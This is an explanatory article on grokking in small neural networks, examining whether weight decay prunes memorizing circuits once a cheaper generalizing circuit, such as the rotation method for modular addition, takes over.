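# Circuit cleanup after grokking: does training prune unused computation?

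## What is grokking, and what would count as pruning?

Grokking is a pattern in the training of small neural networks in which a network answers its training examples almost perfectly early on, but its accuracy on other examples rises only much later, sometimes after hundreds of times as many training steps. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. The usual explanation of the late rise is that two mechanisms form inside the same network, one that stores the training examples and one that computes the general rule. By the end of training, little remains of the stored examples. This raises the broader question of whether training clears away any computation that a network does not use, or only replaces a less efficient computation with a more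 efficient one that does the same job.

### Modular addition and the discovery of grokking

Much of the evidence comes from one task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to check every one. The experimenter trains the network only on a random subset of the pairs (the training set) and tests it on the rest (the test set). Accuracy on the test set shows whether the network has learned to add or has only memorized answers.

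Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for a dozen mathematical operations, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 8 is next to 9. In their most striking run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

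The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and the training set was 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, the gap between the two accuracy curves tended to close. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table. Grokking therefore requires a rule that the network can find in the time available and a training set small enough that the network memorizes it before generalizing.

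Power and colleagues also tried various changes to the training procedure. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, helped most. On the permutation task, it more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most of the alternatives. But the division run described above used no weight decay, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. Weight decay therefore cannot be the only cause of grokking, even though most later explanations start from it.

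A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a simpler set-up in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with 30 percent of the input pairs (about 3,830) as the training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, and test accuracy approached it after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The researchers divided the run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, the phase in which the remaining memorizing components disappear.

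### Why a network with perfect accuracy keeps changing

It may seem odd that anything happens after training accuracy reaches 100 percent. The reason is that training does not optimize accuracy directly. For each input, the network produces one raw score, or logit, for every possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Training then tries to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training set. For a single example with correct answer c and logits o,

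$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_y e^{o_y}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{y \neq c} e^{\,o_y - o_c}\Big).$$

Every exponential in the last expression is positive, so the loss is the logarithm of a number greater than 1 and never reaches zero. Suppose the correct logit leads each of the 112 wrong ones by the same margin. With a margin of 1, the network always answers correctly, but it gives the correct answer a probability of only 2.4 percent, and the loss is 3.74. At a margin of 5 the loss is 0.56, at 10 it is about 0.005, and at 20 it is about 0.00000023. The last figure is close to the test loss of the main network in Nanda and colleagues, about 0.00000024. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, that once a network is right on every training example, multiplying all its logits by any constant above 1 lowers the loss further.

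The straightforward way to larger logits is larger weights, and here weight decay pushes the other way. Most of the grokking experiments use AdamW, an optimizer, which is the procedure that turns the gradient (a measure of how the loss changes as each weight changes) into an actual adjustment. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the version in a widely used software library, each step has two parts:

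$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}.$$

Here θ is a weight, η the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The fraction is the gradient step, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, plus a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. Nanda and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.001 and the decay coefficient to 1, so each step first multiplied every weight by 0.999. A weight that received no gradient would halve about every 693 steps and be roughly 22,000 times smaller after 10,000 steps. This decay is strong compared with the PyTorch default coefficient of 0.01, or the 0.1 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for large language models. With the PyTorch default and the same learning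 rate, halving would take about 69,000 steps.

AdamW was designed to shrink every weight by the same factor. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) reported that common software added the penalty on large weights to the loss gradient. The older optimizer, Adam, then rescaled the two together, so weights with a history of large gradients shrank less than the others. AdamW applies the decay separately, so a weight loses the same fraction at each step whether or not it takes part in a useful computation. Any difference in which weights last must therefore come from the gradient step, which restores some weights and leaves others to decline.

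Once the network fits the training data, larger logits barely reduce the loss, while weight decay keeps shrinking each weight by the same fraction. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, after memorization, training approximately minimizes the overall size of the weights while staying among settings with zero loss. This is an idealization for cross-entropy, which never reaches exactly zero, but it describes well enough how the network drifts toward smaller weights through settings that fit the training data about equally well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise attributes grokking on this task to two forces, loss minimization and weight decay. Neither description is enough to predict which computations inside the network will shrink.

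### Needed, redundant and unused circuits

A circuit is a set of weights in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea to a research program that Olah and colleagues began in 2020, which treated networks as assemblies of understandable parts. In modular addition, the generalizing circuit computes the rule and is unusually well understood. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds numbers by combining the rotations. The memorizing circuit gives the right answers only on the training pairs. Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand how it works, and they estimate its share of the logits as whatever the generalizing circuit does not explain.

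Engineers usually prune a network by deleting weights outright. Weight decay only shrinks them, and repeatedly multiplying a weight by 0.999 never makes it exactly zero, so pruning by weight decay needs a looser standard. A sensible functional standard is that training has pruned a circuit when its contribution to the logits is so small that deleting what remains would make practically no difference, even on inputs that used to activate it. Whether to expect this depends on how removing the circuit would affect performance on the training data, and there are three cases to distinguish.

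A circuit is needed if nothing else in the network can do what it does. Suppose one training example has a wrong label, "100 + 50 = 12". The general rule gives 37, so the network can produce 12 only if some part of it stores the exception. If weight decay weakens that part, the loss on the example rises and the gradient pushes the weights back up. Power and colleagues ran an experiment like this, replacing the answers of up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100 percent training accuracy at some point. They did not look inside the networks for the stored exceptions, but a circuit that computed only the rule could not have produced the substituted answers.

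Now suppose the label is corrected to 37, and a stored entry for this pair adds 10 to the logit for 37 while the generalizing circuit adds another 10. The stored entry is then a redundant circuit, and the generalizing circuit is its substitute, meaning a circuit that gives the same correct outputs on the same training inputs. If the entry vanished, the answer would still be 37, but the loss on the pair would rise from about 0.00000023 to about 0.005. A redundant circuit therefore still affects the outputs, and the gradient still reinforces it somewhat. Varma and colleagues build their main theorem on an idealized version of this case, in which all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data. The training loss then depends only on the circuits' combined strength, and the balance between them depends on their efficiency, meaning how little weight each needs to produce a given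 logit.

A circuit is unused if it doesn't affect the output on any training input. For example, a network might first learn both sums and products, with a plus or multiplication sign in every input, and then continue training on sums alone. If its multiplication circuit adds to the logits only when the multiplication sign is present, no training example activates that circuit after the switch. Weight decay can then shrink the circuit without raising training loss, and the only way to find out whether it survives is to give the network inputs with the multiplication sign again. The addition circuit can't take its place, because it doesn't multiply. This example assumes the two circuits are cleanly separated, but real networks often share weights between computations.

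A circuit can change category during training. A memorizing circuit is needed while nothing else fits the training pairs, and it becomes redundant once the generalizing circuit gives the same answers. It counts as unused only once it stops adding to the logits on those pairs.

It is easy to blur this last distinction. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a small network on 1,200 random sequences of thirty 1s and 0s, where the task was to report whether the first three digits held an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were a distraction. At first the network used all thirty to memorize the sequences. Test accuracy jumped when the last weights on the distracting digits were, in their words, "pruned by weight decay". That may sound like the removal of something idle. But the distracting digits appeared in every training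 sequence, and the weights attached to them had helped to fit the data until other weights computed the answer from the first three digits. What the network lost was redundant. (The experiment also used a different form of decay, which subtracts a constant amount from each weight instead of a constant fraction and so can bring a weight all the way to zero.)

### Two readings of the cleanup

One interpretation, the disuse reading, is that training erodes whatever it does not use. Weight decay shrinks every weight and only the gradient offsets the loss, so a computation that does nothing for the training data decays. On this view, a substitute matters only because it makes the older circuit dispensable. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) makes a similar claim, that once the model fits the training data, weight decay removes weight along the directions in which small changes leave the training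 outputs as they were. It compared ordinary gradient training with learning rules such as feedback alignment, whose updates are not the gradient of the loss and can hold weight in those directions. Feedback alignment fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs, and the amount of weight left in those directions at the end of training separated the runs that grokked from those that did not.

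This is useful evidence about weight decay, but it does not distinguish unused circuits from redundant ones, which create the same kind of direction. In the example above, the output stays the same if the stored entry contributes 1 less to the logit and the generalizing circuit contributes 1 more. The network can lose weight along such a direction only because another circuit makes up the lost contribution.

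On the substitution reading, that takeover is central because training removes a circuit only when a substitute with a lower weight norm handles the same inputs. Nanda and colleagues similarly attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which shrinks the memorizing circuit once the generalizing circuit can solve the task with a lower weight norm. Without a substitute, the loss gradient counteracts weight decay and maintains the circuit. If the substitute has a higher weight norm, weight decay does not push training toward it.

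The disuse reading is ambiguous because "used" can have two meanings. If a circuit is used whenever it affects a training output, then the memorizing circuit is used until it is removed, and the reading does not predict the cleanup. The reading predicts the cleanup only if "not used" also covers circuits that the network could do without. In the table, "not used" has this broader meaning.

| Circuit | Disuse reading | Substitution reading |
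|---|---|---|
| Needed | Stays | Stays |
| Redundant, costlier than its substitute | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Redundant, cheaper than its substitute | Can shrink, since the network could do without it | Stays |
| Unused, with no substitute | Shrinks | No reason to expect removal |

According to Varma and colleagues, the memorizing circuit in an ordinary grokking run is redundant and less efficient than the generalizing circuit that replaces it, meaning that it needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. Such a circuit should shrink under both readings, so its disappearance alone can't show which is right. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to make the memorizing circuit the more efficient of the two, or track a circuit that no training input activates.

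## What was seen when the memorizing circuit disappeared?

Watching one circuit replace another requires telling the two apart inside a single set of weights. Nanda and colleagues could do this for addition modulo 113 because they had worked out how the trained network adds. They went back through the training run and measured, at each stage, how well that method worked by itself and how well the network could still answer the training pairs without it.

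### How the trained network adds

In this small network, an embedding turns each input number into a list of 128 values, an attention layer combines the two lists, and a layer of 512 neurons processes the result to produce the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales internal values, so the size of the logits depends more closely on the size of the weights. They trained the network for 40,000 epochs, about four times as long as it needed to generalize.

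The network adds by rotation. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa by storing the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and it does the same for b. The attention layer and the neurons then multiply and combine these coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

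The results are the coordinates of the point at the angle w(a + b). Adding 113 to a number turns the point through exactly k full circles, so 150 and 37 land in the same place and the wrapping needs no extra step. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the point back by wc:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This cosine is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for the other 112.

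With a single frequency, the correct answer can score barely higher than a wrong one. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network adds the cosines for several key frequencies, which in the main run were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activity. Deleting any key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they blocked the ten directions through which the neurons pass on the key frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each),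 the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

### Measuring each circuit separately

For each possible answer, the logits on all 12,769 pairs form a 113-by-113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites that grid as a sum of 12,769 waves, and the rotation method needs only 20 of them, four for each key frequency.

Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only those 20 waves and a constant, and set all the others to zero. It falls as the rotation circuit improves, even if other parts of the network still interfere with its answers. For excluded loss, they delete those 20 waves, keep everything else and compute the loss on the training pairs only. There is no obvious reason for stored answers to be concentrated in a few frequencies, so their contribution should be spread over all 12,769 waves, and deleting 20 should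 barely affect it. A low excluded loss therefore indicates that the network can answer the training pairs without the rotation circuit.

In the main run, the two measures moved as follows.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
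| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |

During memorization, deleting the key frequencies made little difference. The network fitted the training pairs by some means that did not depend on them.

Training loss and test loss both stayed flat for the next 8,000 epochs. Restricted loss began to fall, however, as a usable rotation circuit formed. Accuracy also improved early when the researchers kept only the key frequencies, so the network could in effect already generalize without the interference. Over the same period, excluded loss rose, meaning that the network fitted the training pairs less and less well with the key frequencies deleted. The memorizing circuit was therefore weakening long before the cleanup phase.

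Test loss fell only during cleanup. Excluded loss had leveled off by then, so by this measure most of the decline in memorized performance on the training pairs was over. The memorizing weights still produced misleading logits on other pairs, and this interference had yet to be removed. The sum of the squared weights, which had declined smoothly during circuit formation, now dropped sharply, and the weights became concentrated in a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues take the shrinking weights as a sign that weight decay drives both circuit formation and cleanup. Their networks didn't grok without some form of regularization, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay while the weight norm grew.

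This order of events fits the substitution reading, because the rotation circuit was largely built before cleanup began, and the memorizing circuit weakened as the rotation circuit took over. It does not rule out the disuse reading, because the growing rotation circuit also made the stored answers unnecessary. The growth of one circuit and the removal of the other overlapped so much that the network never had a finished rotation circuit and an intact memorizing circuit at the same time. A sharper test would start with both circuits complete and track only the removal of the memorizing one.

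Networks trained on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs memorized at about the same rate as networks trained on more data, but had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. At this rate of decay, a weight with no gradient would have shrunk by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷ in that time, so the loss gradient must have kept rebuilding the stored answers while the network had no other way to produce them. Both readings predict this, since the network still needed the memorizing circuit.

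The number of examples to memorize also seems to matter. With a modulus of 53, 30 percent of the pairs is only about 840 examples, and the networks never generalized at the original decay coefficient of 1, but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that such a small table is so easy to memorize that only stronger decay favors the rule. With a modulus of 401, 30 percent of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, and the networks learned the rule immediately, without grokking.

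### What was left at the end

The final network, 26,000 epochs after cleanup had ended, still contained more than the rotation circuit. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's logits, the test loss fell by 70 percent, from about 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, so what they removed had been making the answers slightly worse.

The leftover is smaller than the percentage suggests. If the correct logit leads every wrong one by the same margin, a 70 percent drop in a loss this low corresponds to raising the margin from about 20.0 to 21.2. Accuracy was already perfect. By the functional standard of pruning, training had therefore pruned the memorizing circuit in this network. The result also held in four more runs with different random starting weights. Those networks used three or four key frequencies each, and removing the rest cut their test loss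 by 70 to 74 percent.

The leftover may not consist of stored answers. Neurons that pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero cannot multiply exactly, so a circuit that uses them to multiply will also produce some unwanted terms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) suspect that such terms account for a similar remainder in the networks they studied in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

The embedding had substantial weight at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. The sixth looks like a leftover that training didn't remove, though it must have had some use. Without a gradient sustaining it, weight decay would have reduced it to almost nothing over so many epochs. Even a weak gradient could be enough, because AdamW's rescaling can turn a small but steady gradient into a full-sized update.

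### The same replacement on other tasks

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on a harder kind of arithmetic. Their main network learned to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, and applying two in a row always gives another of the 120. The network had 128 hidden neurons and no attention layer. They trained it on 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs, with the same learning rate and decay coefficient as before.

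This network assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out one permutation after the other. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and rotations on a circle are the special case for modular addition. The network uses two representations. The first is a single number, +1 if the permutation amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. The second is a four-by-four matrix that is different for every permutation.

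The three phases appeared again but took much longer. Memorization took about 2,000 epochs, circuit formation lasted until epoch 87,000, and cleanup lasted until epoch 120,000. The four-by-four representation, without which the network did worse than chance, emerged around epoch 50,000, so the substitute was in place about 37,000 epochs before cleanup began. The even-or-odd part had appeared by about epoch 250, during memorization, but it can't identify an answer by itself.

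A second run of the same experiment generalized in two steps. Test loss fell, stalled around epoch 100,000 while the network learned an additional representation, and then fell again. Chughtai and colleagues attribute both drops to the removal of the memorizing circuit, which suggests that cleanup can stop partway and resume. They also mention that networks with few hidden neurons sometimes dropped the even-or-odd representation late in training as a larger and more useful one took its place. They give no measurements for this, but if this is right, training can also displace part of the general solution when something better covers its inputs.

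Both studies infer the state of the memorizing circuit from what the network can do without its generalizing circuit. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed the neurons directly. Their task, sparse parity, resembles the one Pearce and colleagues used. Each input is a row of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the values at three positions. The network has to learn which three. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples.

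Merrill and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered at a given moment by removing those with the smallest incoming weights and keeping the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. This set was large during memorization and shrank by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. Across five runs, it ended with six neurons three times and eight neurons twice. Eight is enough to give each of the eight possible patterns of three values its own neuron, and the researchers also constructed a solution with six.

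They then traced these few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, the neurons had about the same average weight norm as all the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the rest of the network slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly at first and then died out, and most neurons in the network ended with norms near zero. This is more direct evidence of removal than a rise in excluded loss, because it shows the weights shrinking. These changes also happened closer together than in modular addition. The weight norms showed no long build-up of the replacement circuit before the jump, although a measure tailored to the task might have revealed one.

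Merrill and colleagues also used a different loss function, the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example that the network gets right by a sufficient margin. An example past that margin produces no gradient, so it doesn't help preserve the neurons that helped to fit it. The memorizing circuit disappeared under both this loss and cross-entropy, which suggests that the small gradient cross-entropy leaves on redundant circuits is neither needed for their removal nor enough to prevent it.

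Pearce and colleagues found that, in their version of the parity task, training loss rose slightly just before the network generalized. Fitting the training data slightly less well allowed the network to have smaller weights. Most weights moved smoothly from their memorizing values to their generalizing ones, even though test loss dropped abruptly.

Pearce and colleagues also trained more than a thousand networks on this task, nine for each combination of settings, and found grokking only in a limited range. With too little weight decay the networks kept memorizing, with more they grokked, with still more they generalized without a delay, and with too much they learned nothing. Training usually moves from memorizing to generalizing, but they report that some settings produced networks that began to generalize, switched to memorizing and later switched back. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports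 something closer to the usual pattern, with the circuit concentrating during the delay and not afterwards.

### A second look at the final phase

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, re-examined the phases on addition modulo 113 without choosing any frequencies in advance. Their method splits each output of a trained network into contributions from the training examples and contributions from weight decay. For an input x and a network trained for N steps, it can be written as

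$$f_N(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_s \sum_i \phi_s(x)\cdot g_s(x_i) - \sum_s \phi_s(x)\cdot \eta\lambda\theta_s.$$

Here f₀ is the output before training, φ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight during step s, g is the part of the AdamW adjustment due to training example i, and ηλθ is the amount weight decay subtracts. Because every term belongs to one weight and one step, the terms can be added up by layer or by period. A numerical version reproduced all the trained network's predictions.

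Eichin and colleagues' network fitted the training data by about step 800 and reached 100 percent test accuracy at step 1,939. During memorization, the decoder, the layer that produces the logits, had the most influence. Influence then moved to the attention layer and the first layer of neurons, where a cyclic pattern formed that matches the rotation method. In the last phase, weight decay had more influence than the training examples and acted mainly on the embedding and the decoder. They conclude that test accuracy finally rises because these outer layers align with a computation that the middle layers have already built.

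The researchers acknowledge that their influence scores can't establish cause and effect, but they also moved layers between networks. When they put the trained attention layer and first neuron layer into an otherwise random network, the network generalized within 200 training steps and skipped the usual memorization phase. Moving the attention layer alone had the same effect. They also put the final embedding and decoder into partly trained versions of the network, which improved the predictions, while other combinations made them worse.

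These transplants support the order that Nanda and colleagues found, in which the core of the substitute is in place before the process ends. They also suggest that "cleanup" is too narrow a term. If the outer layers are still being fitted to the new circuit, the sudden fall in test loss reflects construction as well as removal. However, Eichin and colleagues stopped training as soon as test accuracy reached 100 percent. Test loss can keep falling long after that, and removal may account for more of the later decline.

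### Memorization as a remainder

None of these experiments identified how the network stores its training examples. Excluded loss counts whatever remains after removing the key frequencies as memorization, but that remainder may include other computation. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network. If a rotation at another frequency had begun to form and then faded, their measure would have counted it as memorization, even though it was part of an incomplete version of the general rule.

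The measures also assume that the memorizing circuit does not favor the part of the network that the generalizing circuit uses, an assumption Chughtai and colleagues state for their restricted loss. Their averages give some reason for caution. For transformers trained on permutations of five objects, keeping only the expected components of the neurons' activity lowered the loss, as expected if the rest is noise. For transformers trained on addition modulo 113, it raised the average loss from about 0.0000003 to 0.02. One poor run among the four could explain that increase, but the discarded part was evidently sometimes useful.

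The "memorizing" circuit can give right answers on some examples outside the training set, which a pure lookup table would not do. Merrill and colleagues trained a larger transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy before grokking was above chance. The accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set, so a network that had seen 100 + 50 could apparently answer 50 + 100. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy before grokking was near zero.

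*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes memorization, the early phase, as a disturbed version of a "lottery ticket" process, in which training amplifies components that happened to start out favorably. In this account, weight decay then prunes the "residual noise". If that is right, the memorizing and generalizing circuits may share much of their origin, and some of what looks like the removal of one circuit would be the correction of a single, imperfect circuit.

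Memorized answers are easier to recognize when some of the labels are wrong. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that earlier work on arithmetic tasks with corrupted labels found coexisting generalizing and memorizing subnetworks. However, the network needs the memorizing subnetwork to fit the wrong labels, so its survival is little evidence of what happens to memorized answers that the general rule also produces.

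## Why does weight decay favor the cheaper of two circuits?

AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so if the memorizing circuit shrinks while the generalizing circuit grows, the difference must come from the gradient. Varma and colleagues trace that difference to efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

### How a cheaper circuit takes over

Suppose that two circuits in one network both give the right answers on the training set. Training with weight decay roughly minimizes

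$$\text{training loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(\text{parameter norm})^2,$$

where α sets the strength of the decay. Larger logits lower the training loss, whichever circuit supplies them, while larger weights raise the second term. If the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2 to produce the logits that the generalizing circuit produces with a norm of 1, it adds 4 to the squared norm where the other would add 1. Shifting the work to the generalizing circuit lowers the total without changing a single training answer.

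This explains why the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one, but not why the replacement is delayed. Grokking also requires the generalizing circuit to form more slowly, so that the memorizing circuit dominates at first and loses its weight later. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the generalizing circuit is slow to form.

In a simulation built to check whether these conditions are enough, each circuit was a fixed lookup table, and training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. The generalizing table was right on every input, while the memorizing table was right on the training inputs and confidently wrong elsewhere. The generalizing table had a norm of 1, the memorizing table had a norm of 2, and the generalizing table was set to grow slowly at first. It began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then took over from the memorizing table, so test loss fell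 late. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss and grokking did not occur.

In a third run, they raised the generalizing table's norm to 4. That table never grew, and test loss stayed high. A correct general rule was available, but the memorizing table remained because it had the smaller norm. However, they set the norms by hand, so the simulation cannot show that a general rule needs a smaller norm than memorization in real networks.

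Varma and colleagues also tracked one randomly chosen training run of a real transformer on addition modulo 113. By step 200, its training accuracy was perfect and its parameter norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the generalizing circuit's logit for the correct answer had overtaken the memorizing circuit's. Test loss started to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

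Between steps 200 and 1,500, the logits from both circuits rose while the total weight norm fell. The researchers suggest that training was removing irrelevant parameters. If so, some of the early drop in norm was separate from the later replacement of one circuit by the other. However, their measure of each circuit's logits tends to attribute some of the memorizing circuit's contribution to the generalizing circuit, because both favor the same answers on training inputs.

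### Why memorizing gets more expensive with more data

Varma and colleagues argue that whether the general rule is the circuit that needs less weight depends on the amount of training data. When one example is added to a trained network's training set, the weights can stay as they are if the network already answers it correctly; otherwise, the network needs extra weight to fit it.

The rotation circuit gives the right answer to any new sum, so the weight norm it needs for a given logit should not depend on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new example to get it right, so the norm it needs should rise as examples are added. Memorizing should therefore need less norm than the rotation circuit for a handful of examples and more for thousands. The critical dataset size is the point where the two norms are equal.

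They tested the argument by training one-layer transformers, each with only one kind of circuit. For pure memorization, they gave the training pairs random labels, which leave no rule to learn, and attributed the whole parameter norm to memorization. For pure generalization, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the wave patterns of the rotation method. In both groups they varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random starting weights. They sorted the networks into six bands by the size of the correct logit and compared parameter norms within each band.

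As predicted, the norm needed to produce the same logit grew with the dataset in memorizing networks, which had more examples to store, and stayed flat in generalizing networks.

These are averages, however, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights could differ considerably in efficiency. The most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that many circuits can implement the same method with different efficiency, and that the starting weights determine which one training finds. For the rotation method, one set of key frequencies may be more efficient than another. The rule therefore tends to be more efficient than memorizing, and this tendency strengthens with more data, but any single network may be an exception.

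Random labels may also make memorizing seem to require a larger weight norm than it does in an ordinary run. With true sums, a network can store 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 as one fact. Random labels usually give the two orders different answers, so the network must store both. Varma and colleagues recognize that there are two kinds of memorization but do not think the difference matters for their analysis. The difference could move the crossover to a larger dataset, but it gives no reason to doubt that the weight norm needed for memorizing rises with dataset size.

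### When the costlier circuit shrinks and when it disappears

Even if one circuit is cheaper, training could leave the other with a reduced share or with nothing. Varma and colleagues work out which to expect in a simplified model. Each circuit i has a norm Pᵢ, measured when all the circuits produce logits of the same average size. Training can change only a multiplier wᵢ, which they call the circuit's weight and which cannot be negative. A circuit with weight wᵢ produces wᵢ times its standard logits, and its norm is

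$$w_i^{1/\kappa}\,P_i.$$

The constant κ (kappa) describes how quickly a network's output grows as its weights grow. In a simple network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. With three layers, doubling every weight doubles the weight norm and makes the logits eight times larger.

The model then adds up the training loss and the decay penalty:

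$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa} P_i\big)^2,$$

where Cᵢ stands for the standard logits of circuit i. The main result, Theorem D.4, has a strong premise. Every circuit must produce identical logits on the training data, for the wrong answers as well as the right one, so moving weight from one circuit to another leaves the training loss unchanged. All that remains is to find the split with the smallest penalty, and each circuit's share of the penalty is proportional to

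$$w_i^{2/\kappa}\,P_i^2.$$

If κ is exactly 2, this penalty is proportional to the weight, so it is smallest when the lowest-norm circuit carries all the weight. If κ is above 2, the penalty per unit of weight falls as a circuit's weight grows, which favors concentration even more. In both cases, any circuit with a higher norm than the lowest-norm one has a weight of exactly zero at the minimum.

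If κ is below 2, the cost per unit rises as a circuit grows, and the first small amount of any circuit is almost free. The minimum therefore includes some of every circuit. It lies where adding a little more weight would cost the same in each of them, which gives

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

The simulation used circuits with norms of 1 and 2 and κ = 1.2. The exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, so at the minimum the norm-2 circuit has 2⁻³, or one eighth, of the norm-1 circuit's weight. If the two weights add up to 1, the squared norm is 4 with all the weight on the norm-2 circuit, 1 with all of it on the norm-1 circuit, and about 0.92 with the 8/9 and 1/9 split. Deleting the norm-2 circuit entirely would therefore be slightly worse than keeping a little of it.

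The result is sensitive to κ. For the same two norms, the costlier circuit keeps the following share.

| κ | Exponent | Weight of the costlier circuit, relative to the cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1/4 |
| 1.2 | −3 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | −6 | 1/64 |
| 1.9 | −38 | About 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 or more | None | 0 |

Training can shrink a circuit to an eighth of the other's weight without pruning it by the functional standard. Suppose the generalizing circuit has weight 8, the memorizing circuit has weight 1, and there are 113 possible answers. On a training pair, the two circuits together give the correct answer a margin of 9, for a loss of about 0.014. Deleting the memorizing circuit reduces the margin to 8 and raises the loss to about 0.037. On a test pair, the generalizing circuit gives the correct answer a score of 8, and the memorizing circuit gives a wrong answer a score of 1. Test accuracy would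 be perfect with or without the memorizing circuit, so perfect test accuracy is no evidence that the circuit is gone.

It is unclear which value of κ describes a real network. A one-layer transformer passes its input through more than two sets of weights, so the layer-counting rule would imply complete deletion. But skip connections let signals bypass some of those weights, so the rule does not strictly apply. Varma and colleagues say their theory does not determine which case occurs, and some of their runs near the critical dataset size ended with a mixture of both circuits.

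The theorem also describes where the loss is lowest, but doesn't show that training gets there. When κ is above 2, the first small amount of a new circuit adds a disproportionately large weight penalty. A network that relies entirely on the less efficient circuit can then get stuck, because any small step toward the more efficient one raises the total loss. The loss would be lowest with the less efficient circuit deleted, but something other than weight decay would have to start the growth of the more efficient one.

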